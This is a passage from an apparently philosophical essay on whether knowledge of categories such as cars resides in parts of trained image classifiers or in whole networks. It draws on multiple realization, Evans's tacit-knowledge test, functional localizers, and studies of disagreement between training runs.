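2. The order of the scores is unchanged, so a second network that produces the new scores gives every picture the same label as the first.
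3. The scores of each network are weighted sums of its last hidden layer. Since no linear map relates the two sets of scores, Dong and colleagues conclude that none relates the two layers.

The third step is too strong. It assumes that one can recover a layer's activity from the scores, which is generally impossible when the layer has more units than there are labels, as in the case they consider. A single layer could contain both the original and the squared scores, and different outgoing weights could read out either set. The argument does show that two networks can give identical labels without having linearly related layers, but such networks are not equivalent in every respect. With softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, the first network in the example gives "car" a probability of about 88%, and the second gives it 99.97%.

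Dong and colleagues accept that no proof is possible for networks of the same design that differ only in their starting weights, so they turned to experiments. They trained pairs of such networks in six designs and measured how much of the variance in one network's layer a linear map from the other network could explain. Depending on the design, the average was 63.4% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and 53.6% to 65.9% on CIFAR-100. They also deliberately trained one pair to differ, by pushing the second network towards a nonlinear transformation of the first one's scores. The figure for this pair on CIFAR-10 was 51.2%, lower than for any ordinary pair.

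These results give only limited support to the whole-network view. Equally accurate networks could have very different layers, but ordinary training seems to produce only some of the possible variation. More than half of the variance was linearly predictable in every design.

Explained variance was lowest when Dong and colleagues compared only the most selective units of each network, and it rose as they included less selective ones. This isn't necessarily evidence against car units, because the smaller groups also contained fewer units to predict from, which would lower explained variance whatever the units were like.

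### Knowledge and whole agents

Some philosophers would not ascribe knowledge to parts even if every training run were identical. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argue that words like "know" and "see" apply to living creatures because of what those creatures do, and that applying them to all or part of a brain is a confusion, which they call the mereological fallacy. Clark makes a related suggestion, which he traces to Gilbert Ryle, that everyday talk of belief leaves open whether anything smaller than a whole organism in its surroundings has such contents. But this reasoning does not favor whole networks over their parts, because an image classifier is not a creature either. Clark thinks that a single network that tells mines from rocks is too impoverished to really believe anything. The reasoning also does not refute the technical claim about components, because a part can meet Harding's three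 criteria without being a knower, just as a page can contain information about cars without knowing anything.

### Whole networks differ too

A more basic problem with the inference from different realizations is that whole networks also differ from run to run. Ramsey and colleagues were describing whole networks when they claimed a lack of common features, and the complete weights of two runs differ at least as much as any pair of their units. The parallel to premise (3) would be that if a network's weights together carried the knowledge, the same weights would recur wherever the capacity does. They don't, so by the same reasoning the whole network, described by its weights, doesn't carry the knowledge either.

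The natural reply is that the whole network has the knowledge under a different description. It labels pictures of cars "car", and every successful run fits that description. The same reply works for parts, because their function also recurs across runs. The car direction in toy network A and the car unit in B have different incoming weights, but both fit the description "a direction whose removal eliminates the car score and leaves the bicycle score unchanged".

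The one real difference between the whole network and its parts is that the whole's function recurs by definition when two runs have the same capacity, while each run may not have a part with a matching function. Such a part is nearly guaranteed in the last hidden layer, because the car score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Whether every run has one in earlier layers is an open question. InceptionV1 has its car unit in an earlier layer, but another network might spread its handling of cars so widely that removing any part of those layers would harm performance on all the labels about equally.

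The whole-network view would then be right about that layer. But the evidence would come from removing parts of that network, and comparing it with other runs would add nothing. If removing a small subspace instead disabled only car recognition, the network would lose that ability whether or not another run had a similar subspace. Differences between runs are therefore poor evidence about whether a given network keeps its knowledge in one of its parts.

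### Which differences count

The argument also works only if different training runs produce the same capacity in different ways. Several philosophers think such cases are rarer than they seem, even among animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their objections.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that believers in multiple realization describe mental states coarsely but brain states in fine detail. If both are described at the same level of detail, they claim, the mismatch between one mental state and many brain states disappears. Neuroscientists rely on similarities between brains when they study other species to learn about human vision.

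In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro posed a dilemma about two devices that seem to do the same job in different ways. If the devices differ in no property that matters to the job, there is only one realization. If they do differ in such a property, they are different kinds of device, and the only laws that cover both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can be used to catch mice.

Polger and Shapiro later allowed that some cases escape the dilemma. In their 2016 book, they require that the differences between two mechanisms be relevant to the function they share and help make that function the same. Human eyes and the compound eyes of insects pass this test. In one experiment that fails it, researchers rerouted nerve fibers from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could see, but less well than normal ferrets, so the function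 had changed along with the mechanism. The light-sensitive pigments in human eyes also fail, because they vary from person to person only in the way that people with normal color vision ordinarily vary.

That last case is the closest to training runs. If different seeds produce only the ordinary variation among individuals of one kind, Polger and Shapiro would not count two runs as different realizations. But it is hard to know which variation is ordinary. They leave it to scientists in the relevant fields to decide which differences matter, and Mark Couch has objected that scientists often disagree about this. Researchers agree even less about how to classify the mechanisms inside neural networks.

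McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, use artificial networks to criticize the appeal to a common grain. A network could share a "brain area" with a person only if we defined brain areas purely by function. We could then identify executive function (the control of thought and action) with activity in the prefrontal cortex, but "prefrontal cortex" would refer to something silicon could also realize. The theory that mental states are brain states would survive only by defining states by their function, as its opponents do.

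This is a serious problem for that theory but not for claims about parts of networks. Someone can say that a direction represents cars without identifying it with particular weights. If describing networks in less detail makes "car direction" a functional term that applies to many runs, then premise (2) is false, which is what those who attribute knowledge to parts want to show.

McGrath and Russin also accept that multiple realization shows psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds, but they deny that it lets psychologists ignore brains and networks. Their example is chess, which people can play with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand. A pawn is not identical to any kind of object, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from noticing that the pieces in the front row all look alike. Similarly, even if each training run produced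 a network that recognized cars in its own way, examining the parts of one network could still reveal what recognizing cars involves.

They are more cautious about whether deep networks are already a case of multiple realization. They call these networks the most plausible artificial examples so far of human capacities, including object recognition, in another medium. But they add that establishing this for a particular network and capacity would take more detailed technical and philosophical work.

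### Three pairs of networks

The objections about grain become clearer when applied to three pairs of networks that differ by increasing amounts.

On all of these accounts, two networks that differ only in the order of their units are one realization, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, and a description that separated them would be too fine-grained.

**A rotated network.** Toy networks A and B are harder to judge. Their incoming weights differ, and their outgoing weights differ in a way that exactly compensates. Ken Aizawa argues that compensating differences of this general sort do produce multiple realization, and that they answer Shapiro's dilemma because the resulting property is exactly the same. On his account, A and B may well be different realizations. Polger and Shapiro's test suggests they are not, since both networks detect the same two features and give them the same weight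 in each score. The second verdict seems better, but the choice of grain needs care. Multiplying the incoming and outgoing weights gives the same table for A and B, but it would do so for any two networks that compute the same scores without activation functions. If that table were the right description of the mechanism, no two such networks could be different realizations. It is more useful to compare which features each network detects and how it combines them. A and B are still the same by this standard, but two networks with activation functions could differ while giving the same answers.

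Toy network D gives the same scores as A on the test pictures, but the two differ in a relevant way because D's road and sky units rely on different evidence. For a car in a showroom, with no road or sky in view, A's car score is 2 and D's is −2. Shapiro's dilemma therefore applies. If the capacity is only to sort ordinary photographs, A and D share it and realize it differently. If it is to recognize cars across varied images, D lacks it, and premise (1) is false.

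Colin Klein's work on materials suggests a test for less obvious cases. Discoveries about brittle steel seldom apply to brittle glass, and Klein takes this as a sign that brittleness is not a single scientific kind. Researchers could likewise check whether discoveries about a network from one training run apply to a network from another. If removing the wheels from pictures of cars lowers the car score by a similar amount in both networks, and covering the road affects neither score, there is some reason to treat the networks as the same realization, even if their units match poorly.

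The argument for the whole-network view needs two runs that rely on different features, or combine them in different ways, and still agree about showroom cars, sketches and silhouettes. None of these examples includes such a pair.

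## The view that each network has its own knowing part

Suppose researchers did find two runs that relied on different features and still agreed about showroom cars, sketches and silhouettes. Suppose also that removing a few units from the first network had destroyed its recognition of cars without affecting its other labels. The claim that those units carry the first network's knowledge of cars is about that network alone, so no other run could refute it. People who take this view reject premise (3) of the argument from different realizations, that a part carrying the knowledge would recur wherever the capacity does. They can accept that the two runs have the same capacity and that none of their components correspond.

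The claim can still be wrong, because the component might carry no information about cars or later layers might ignore it. Harding's criteria test for these problems within the one network. Results from other runs can still affect how confident anyone should be before testing. If a search method had picked out idle units in nineteen runs, it would be sensible to doubt the unit it picked in the twentieth until someone had removed that unit and checked the effect.

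### Identities for one kind of structure

Lewis's reply to Putnam, that pain could be one state in humans and another in mollusks, is an early version of this idea. Jaegwon Kim later developed it into an account of what he called local reductions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim agreed that multiple realization rules out a general reduction of psychology to a physical science, but he thought it allowed laws that cover only one kind of structure:

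Any system with structure S has mental state M exactly when it has physical state P.

A different structure can have a different P. Kim expected the relevant structures to be narrower than biological species, and he thought science is full of such local laws. Temperature is the usual example. In a gas it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, while in a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. The temperature of a gas still depends on its molecules, despite these differences.

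For an image classifier, S could be the network that one run produced, and P some activity in one of its components. Kim's law is stronger than the view needs, because it makes P necessary and sufficient for M. A component can carry knowledge that the network uses even if the network can also reach the answer "car" without it.

Ned Block objected in 1978 that if psychologists narrow their kinds this far, they lose almost every generalization that holds across different realizers. Terence Horgan added that a mental state might have several realizations even in one person at one moment. Similarly, a trained network could have one group of units for cars seen from the front and another for cars seen from the side. No single unit would then carry the network's knowledge of cars, although the two groups together might.

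A second source for the view is the philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts and shows how their organized activity produces something the system does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who study the insides of neural networks are looking for explanations of this kind. One reason they give for looking inside is that a task can have many solutions, so researchers can't tell from a network's answers how it reached them. On this approach, differences between training runs are a reason to examine each network and don't count against what researchers find there. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true division into parts, so what counts as the knowing part may depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

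### A test for tacit knowledge

Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell apart two systems that behave identically but know different things. In 1981 he described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence. Another has a rule for each name and predicate, plus a way to combine them. Both theories give the same meaning for every sentence, so we can't tell from a speaker's understanding of the sentences which theory the speaker tacitly knows.

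Evans thought the difference lay in the causes of that understanding. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on this proposal, tacit knowledge consists of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and the right theory has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions. If a speaker knows the theory with a rule for each word, a single state helps to explain why the speaker understands all ten sentences that contain the name "a". A speaker who lost that state would stop understanding all ten, whereas a speaker who knew only the list could lose one and keep the other nine. Learning is also evidence, because someone with a rule for each word can understand new combinations of familiar words. Martin Davies developed the proposal in 1987 and 1989. He required a common causal factor wherever the theory uses a common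 rule, and he added patterns of revision as evidence. If a speaker changes a belief about one sentence, the related beliefs should change too.

Networks A and B from the wheel-and-window example suit this test well, because they give the same eight scores for the four possible pictures. Two theories entail all eight scores:

- **Feature theory:** A wheel adds 1 to both scores, and its absence subtracts 1 from both. A window adds 1 to the car score and subtracts 1 from the bicycle score, and its absence does the reverse.
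- **Kind theory:** One rule gives the car score for every combination of wheel and window, and a separate rule gives the bicycle score.

Removing A's wheel unit leaves a car score of v and a bicycle score of −v, which is what remains of the feature theory without its wheel rule. Removing B's car unit eliminates the four car scores and leaves the four bicycle scores intact, as deleting the car rule from the kind theory would. By this test, A tacitly knows the feature theory and B tacitly knows the kind theory. B's car unit carries B's knowledge of cars, whether or not A has a similar unit.

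But this verdict depends entirely on damage to single units. Learning and revision don't separate the two networks. Suppose someone continues to train both on the same pictures with plain gradient descent, which moves every weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If A's weights are W₁ and W₂, B's are QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is a rotation with a reflection. For such a Q, B's gradients are QG₁ and G₂Q⁻¹, where G₁ and G₂ are A's. After a step of size η, B's incoming weights are

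QW₁ − ηQG₁ = Q(W₁ − ηG₁)

and the outgoing weights work the same way. B is therefore still a rotated copy of A after every step. Correcting both networks on one picture changes their scores for all the other pictures identically.

A's car direction does the same job as B's car unit, so if directions can be common causal factors, both networks know both theories. That seems the better conclusion here, since nothing in how A or B works makes a unit more important than any other direction. ReLUs prevent this kind of free rotation, so Evans's test should distinguish real classifiers from one another better than it distinguishes A from B, although someone still has to decide which components to test.

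### Finding a part by its role

Evans's test applies to a component that someone has already picked out. To look for the corresponding part in another run, researchers can borrow a method from neuroscience, where nobody expects to match the individual neurons of two people. A functional localizer compares a brain's responses to one category of picture with its responses to others. Researchers run the same localizer on each person and take the tissue that responds more to faces, for example, as that person's face area. Likewise, they can run one localizer on every network and select the units that respond more to the chosen category, regardless of the units' index numbers or their correlation with units in another run.

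Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that carries it, from its content, which is what it represents. Two networks can have different vehicles for the same content.

The most detailed use of a localizer in a vision network comes from Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet by contrastive learning, without labels. They then took these steps:

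1. They showed the network 288 gray pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, along with 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. They treated every position in a channel as a separate unit.
2. They showed it 400 color pictures from a different set, to see whether the units kept their preferences.
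3. They trained a layer of weights on top of the network to assign the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The correct label was among the five highest-scoring ones 61.5% of the time.
4. They set all the face-selective units to zero and measured the accuracy for each label again. They repeated this for the other kinds of selective unit and for random groups of the same size.

The units kept their preferences on the new pictures. Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten labels it affected most, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on those same labels by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten labels using one half of the test pictures and measured the damage on the other half, so the result isn't an artifact of picking the worst cases. Removing random units produced no meaningful differences between labels.

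This is good evidence that the network used the selective units. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* cautions that setting units to zero can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to what the units represent. But general disruption would not explain why silencing face units and scene units affected such different labels. Prince and colleagues also found that silencing the face units in the first five layers weakened the response to faces in the sixth, so the units seem to form a route through the network.

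It is less clear what the knowledge in these units is about. ImageNet has no label for faces, and the labels on which performance fell most included several dog breeds, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures often contain people. The units are called "face-selective" because of how they responded to the localizer, but they may have a broader role in the network.

### The same localizer in other networks

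Those removals were done in a single trained network, so they don't show whether another random seed would produce units with the same function. Topographic networks, which arrange their units on a sheet and are trained to make neighboring units respond similarly, provide some evidence about preferences across seeds. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), clusters selective for tools, scenes and faces appeared in every trained seed. Maps of the same preferences in ordinary convolutional networks had no visible structure in any seed. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (2021) compared four random starts of another topographic design. The face and body clusters were next to each other in every run, but only some runs also had a small cluster for objects in general.

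That extra cluster is a small example of how, on this view, one run can have a part that another lacks. If the network uses that part, its absence from other runs is no objection. But the maps show only what units respond to, not whether the networks relied on those units.

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, ran the same localizer on eight ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels. The networks differed in training method, a larger change than a new seed. In the last layer tested, about 3.6% of units were face-selective on average, and in every network these units, as a group, responded more to faces than to other images in two further sets of pictures. They also responded more to animal faces and to objects that look like faces than to ordinary objects. In every network, they responded more to curved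 objects and textures than to angular ones.

The face units responded differently across networks to some other pictures. In only one network did they respond significantly more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four networks showed the opposite pattern. Pictures of eyes alone produced a larger response than objects in four networks and a smaller one in three. All eight networks have face units by the localizer's standard, but on a finer description those units do different things.

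Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, explain how this can happen. A unit passes the test whether it responds only to faces or responds to everything but slightly more to faces. They compared 35 trained networks with the brains of eight people, using 515 photographs. After correction for noise, the average response of one person's fusiform face area correlated at about 0.98 with another's. The agreement between the best network's face units and the brain was 0.32 lower, and the networks also differed considerably from one another. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a network's 339 face units and the human face area, but it compared averages for ten categories, which are much easier to match.

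### A localizer can return something every time

A network has so many units that, for almost any category, some units will prefer it. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports an average of 250 face-selective units in each of 100 networks with random weights. The layer had 43,264 units, so with a two-sided significance threshold of 0.001, chance would produce only about 22 that preferred faces. The rest were probably responding to something real in the pictures, such as a typical outline or pattern of contrast. But a network with random weights has not learned to recognize anything.

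Testing units on new pictures exposes most of these false positives. In Prince and colleagues' untrained network, 14.6% of the units in one layer passed the localizer for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained units' preferences did not carry over to the second set of pictures. Janini and Cichy got the same result with an untrained ResNet-50. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks (four designs with five seeds each), and none met their strict threshold for all three categories. They had to lower the threshold to obtain units in every network, and those units' preferences did not hold up consistently on new pictures.

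The criterion has to be fixed in advance because the answer depends on it. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, found that 2.01% of the units in a late layer of a ResNet-50 were face-selective. After further training that also required the network to produce language embeddings (numerical codes for verbal meaning), 7.01% were face-selective, but these units were less selective. A researcher who took the top 2% of units in both networks would have missed the increase. Taking a top percentage also always selects some units, even if none has the role.

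The choice of pictures matters as much as the threshold. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) argues that localizers use selected pictures and so presuppose the categories they appear to discover. Every "object" in Prince and colleagues' localizer was a car or a guitar, so a unit that passed as object-selective might have responded to cars, to guitars or to something they share. A localizer for cars would need vans, buses and bicycles among its comparison pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that two standard localizers picked out very different units in the same networks, which is a serious problem for a claim about *the* part with a given role. Removing each set of units separately could help show which, if either, the network relies on.

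A localizer can also select units that aren't especially important to the task. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that handle both text and images. They used one localizer for reasoning about other people's beliefs and another for arithmetic, and removed the 1% of units that each ranked highest. This did not reduce accuracy significantly more than removing random units or the lowest-ranked ones. On one mathematics test, removing the lowest-ranked units reduced accuracy most. The results show why researchers who find a component with a localizer still need to check that the network uses it, although none of these tests involved object recognition.

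### Does the role explain anything?

Block's complaint applies to individual networks too, since a claim about B's car unit that concerns only B seems to predict nothing about the next run. But an explanation of one system doesn't have to be a law about all of them, and this one predicts a good deal about B, including how B will score new pictures and which errors it will make, such as mistaking a bicycle under a window for a car.

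People who want a more general claim can make one about the role. They can predict that any AlexNet trained the same way on ImageNet will contain units that pass Prince and colleagues' localizer, and that removing those units will harm recognition of dogs more than recognition of places. Training networks from twenty new seeds could prove this wrong. If the prediction held, it would be the kind of generalization Block feared losing, and it would not require any unit in one run to match a unit in another.

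However, the role must be narrow enough that a successful network could lack a part that fills it. If "the part that knows cars" means whatever part the network needs to recognize cars, an entire layer will usually qualify, and saying that each run has such a part only repeats that each run recognizes cars. The claim becomes informative when researchers find the part with one test and check what it does with another. Prince and colleagues found their units with gray localizer pictures, then removed them and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The second result didn't follow from the first, since Jamaa and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find one.

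Even a successful role claim only identifies which component has the knowledge, without explaining how that component does its job. InceptionV1's car unit detects cars through its incoming weights, which favor windows above and wheels below. A car unit from another training run might rely on headlights and license plates. Both units could pass the same localizer, and removing either could leave its network unable to recognize cars while affecting nothing else, but the full explanation of how each network recognizes cars would differ.

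## Whether the runs have the same capacity at all

A network that detects cars by their headlights and one that detects them by their wheels may also recognize different cars. If so, the argument from different realizations fails at premise (1), that the runs have the same capacity, regardless of how their parts compare. Nearly equal accuracy, the usual evidence for premise (1), doesn't establish it, because accuracy measures only how many pictures a network gets right, not which ones.

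### Equal accuracy, different answers

The disagreement rate of two networks f and g is the share of test images that they label differently. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard formula:

D(f, g) = E[1(f(x) ≠ g(x))]

1(…) equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, and E is the average over the test images. Whenever two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so D can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the images.

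D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On average, two of them disagreed on 16.0% of the images. They would have disagreed on about 48% if they had never got the same image wrong. The lower figure implies that each network also got wrong at least two-thirds of the images the other got wrong.

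The 16% covers all 1,000 labels, so it doesn't measure how often two runs disagree about cars. It also includes cases where the networks name two different breeds of dog, even though both recognized a dog.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four designs on each of five kinds of medical image. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random weights of the last layer. The share of images on which at least two of the 50 copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Adding networks to the comparison can only raise this share, so it isn't comparable with the 16% for pairs.

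All but two of these 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. For some groups, this is weak evidence of equal ability. In one ultrasound group, for example, accuracy varied by as much as 16%, yet the differences were not statistically significant.

Disagreement tends to fall as accuracy rises. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a larger network, accuracy on one type of scan rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all the copies agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On X-rays, where the larger network was no more accurate, that share hardly changed.

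A result that Yiding Jiang and colleagues published in 2021 gives a theoretical reason to expect this link, and Jordan (2023) gives a short proof of it in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among images that 70% of runs label "cat" and 30% label "dog", 70% really are cats and 30% are dogs. Two randomly chosen runs then disagree about such an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. One randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. Averaged over all images, the disagreement rate equals the error rate. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s had an error rate of 24.1% but a disagreement rate of only 16.0%, so they can't have been calibrated in this sense, and the equality is a rough guide at best.

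### Wheels, headlights or windows

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed an explanation, which they call the multi-view theory, of how equally accurate runs could come to rely on different evidence. A network can recognize a car by its headlights, its wheels or its windows. Most photographs show several of these cues, but some don't. A car photographed from the front may show no wheels.

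Their worked example has two cues for each label. In terms of cars, 80% of the pictures show both wheels and headlights, 10% only wheels and 10% only headlights. Each picture also contains a faint trace of a cue for the other label, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye.

1. The random starting weights happen to favor one cue, and the network learns that cue first. Suppose it is wheels.
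2. Wheels are enough to classify 90% of the training cars. Once the network classifies a picture by a comfortable margin, that picture has almost no further effect on the weights.
3. The other 10% of the cars, which show only headlights, are too few to teach the network about headlights. It memorizes them from the noise in each picture.
4. The network is now right about every training picture but only about 90% of new ones, because memorizing old pictures doesn't help with a new car that shows only headlights.

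A second run that learned headlights would also be 90% accurate. The two runs would disagree about every car that shows only one cue. These make up 20% of the cars, which is the most that two 90% accurate networks can disagree about. Half of all pairs of runs learn the same cue and never disagree, so the average disagreement is 10%, the same as the error rate.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network with many labels. The network gets about half of the single-cue pictures wrong. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) still uses this result as its baseline for ordinary training.

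The theory also explains why ensembles do better than single networks. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. If some detect wheels and others detect headlights, the average can recognize cars by either feature. On CIFAR-100, ten ResNet-34s had an average accuracy of 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while their ensemble reached 76.9%. A single new network trained to reproduce the ensemble's outputs reached 73.7%. One network can therefore learn more than it normally does, which suggests that a run lacks a cue because its training didn't require that cue.

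Allen-Zhu and Li looked for different cues in real networks by making heat maps of the parts of a picture that contribute to its label. They compared ten ResNet-34s trained from different seeds on the same photographs of cars, and the maps highlighted different parts of the car. The theory predicts this, but the maps cover only a few pictures, and a heat map doesn't establish that hiding the highlighted part would change the network's answer.

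Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with groups of 100 ResNet-20s. For each picture, they compared only pairs of networks that gave it the same label, and measured how much the parts most relevant to each network overlapped. They also found that networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features. But they warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two networks work by different causal mechanisms.

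Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiment gives firmer evidence that cues are redundant. They froze the early layers of a trained network and trained new networks on only one-eighth of the channels those layers produced. For one design, single-network accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. The information needed for the right label must be present many times over in that layer. Different seeds could therefore use different cues, though the experiment doesn't show that they do.

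### Luck on the test set

Jordan trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether some seeds produced better networks, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of their advantage was luck.

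Jordan also estimated how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar pictures:

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ Var(error on image i)]

Here n is the number of test images, and each variance is taken across runs. The sum is the variance that would arise if a run's success on each image were an independent coin flip, with a different bias for each image. Subtracting it leaves a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

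This is excellent evidence for premise (1) if "capacity" means average accuracy on ordinary pictures. It is not evidence that the runs give the same answers, since they disagree on individual images. For example, 36.2% of the runs correctly labeled test image 776, so there is a 46% chance that only one of two randomly chosen runs labeled it correctly.

Whether a run classifies one image correctly is also nearly independent of whether it classifies another correctly, which is a problem for the simplest form of the multi-view theory. Suppose half of the runs had learned wheels and half had learned headlights. Given two cars that showed only wheels, 50% of runs would classify both correctly, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Jordan found only five pairs of images in the whole test set that departed from independence by more than 2%, and just four wheel-only cars would produce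 six such pairs. The runs therefore can't differ much in large, all-or-nothing cues, at least on CIFAR-10. They could still differ in many weaker cues, each of which determines the result for a few borderline images.

Independent errors also weaken the evidence from ensembles, because averaging helps whenever networks make different mistakes, whatever the cause.

Another of Jordan's results makes it less likely that the starting weights determine which cues a network uses. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces as much disagreement between runs as a new seed. Jordan replicated this, although the result depended on the length of training. A one-bit change is very unlikely to favor headlights over wheels. Much of the disagreement probably comes from training itself, which magnifies tiny differences.

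### Common features and rare ones

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tried to measure directly which features different runs share. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and took the 50 largest principal components of each network's last hidden layer as its features. They grouped strongly correlated features from different networks and recorded which features were active in which test images. They trained each network on a different random 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, so some of the differences between networks may not be due to the seed.

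The 1,000 features formed 680 groups, about 1.5 features per group on average, so most features can't have been common to many networks. But a few features appeared in a large share of the images, and the more images a feature appeared in, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared many features also tended to make the same mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues describe the differences between runs as a matter of degree rather than an all-or-nothing choice between cues. Some images contain a few common features, which nearly every run learns. Others contain many rare features, and each run learns a different sample of those. Two runs would then agree about typical cars and differ about unusual ones.

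Jiang and colleagues also found that images with fewer features got more confident predictions from the 20 networks as a group. They take this to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, in which every network correctly classifies the images that have all the features. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Allen-Zhu and Li's claim is about cues for the correct label, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted every active feature, including any that are evidence for a wrong label. The images with the most features included odd examples and rare viewpoints, so a high count may indicate a confusing image.

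### The same score after a different history

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, shows how much networks' answers can differ even when their scores match. The experiment varied training history rather than seeds. Each pair of small convolutional networks began with identical weights and learned handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits.

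In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 points of each other while both were at least 97%. These matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of the test digits. Their representations also differed, with an average CKA-based score of 0.139 at the two layers tested, where 0 means perfect agreement. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 further updates on the same data.

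Three percent is a lot of disagreement for networks that made so few mistakes. After 10,000 updates on the mixture, the two networks in a pair disagreed on 2.74% of digits, and their error rates added up to about 2.9% on average. If both figures come from the same test images, the two networks almost never got the same digit wrong. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s, by contrast, shared most of their failures.

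Mutlu also trained a new linear classifier on the last hidden layer of each network. The classifiers for the two histories differed by only 0.09 points with 500 labeled examples per digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. Both networks therefore contained nearly the same information about the digits, though this evidently doesn't guarantee that they give the same answers. One network's arrangement of the information made it slightly easier to learn from a few examples.

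### Unfamiliar pictures

All the comparisons so far used test images similar to the training images. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their 50 ResNet-50s on corrupted copies of ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
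| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The runs differed far more on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, as did its accuracy on one kind of corruption for another. On ObjectNet, the average scores were close, but two runs disagreed on 50.9% of the pictures, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

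More training data and larger networks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 larger models that shared the same pretraining and differed only in how their final training began and proceeded. Their predictions disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet pictures and 25.3% of ObjectNet pictures.

This is consistent with Jordan's finding about luck, which covered only pictures like those in training. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and, after removing the test-set noise, found a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary pictures and 0.257 points on sketches. The second figure is still small, but it reflects real differences between the networks. Jordan left the cause open. If runs learn the same common features but different rare ones, they should differ more on unusual pictures.

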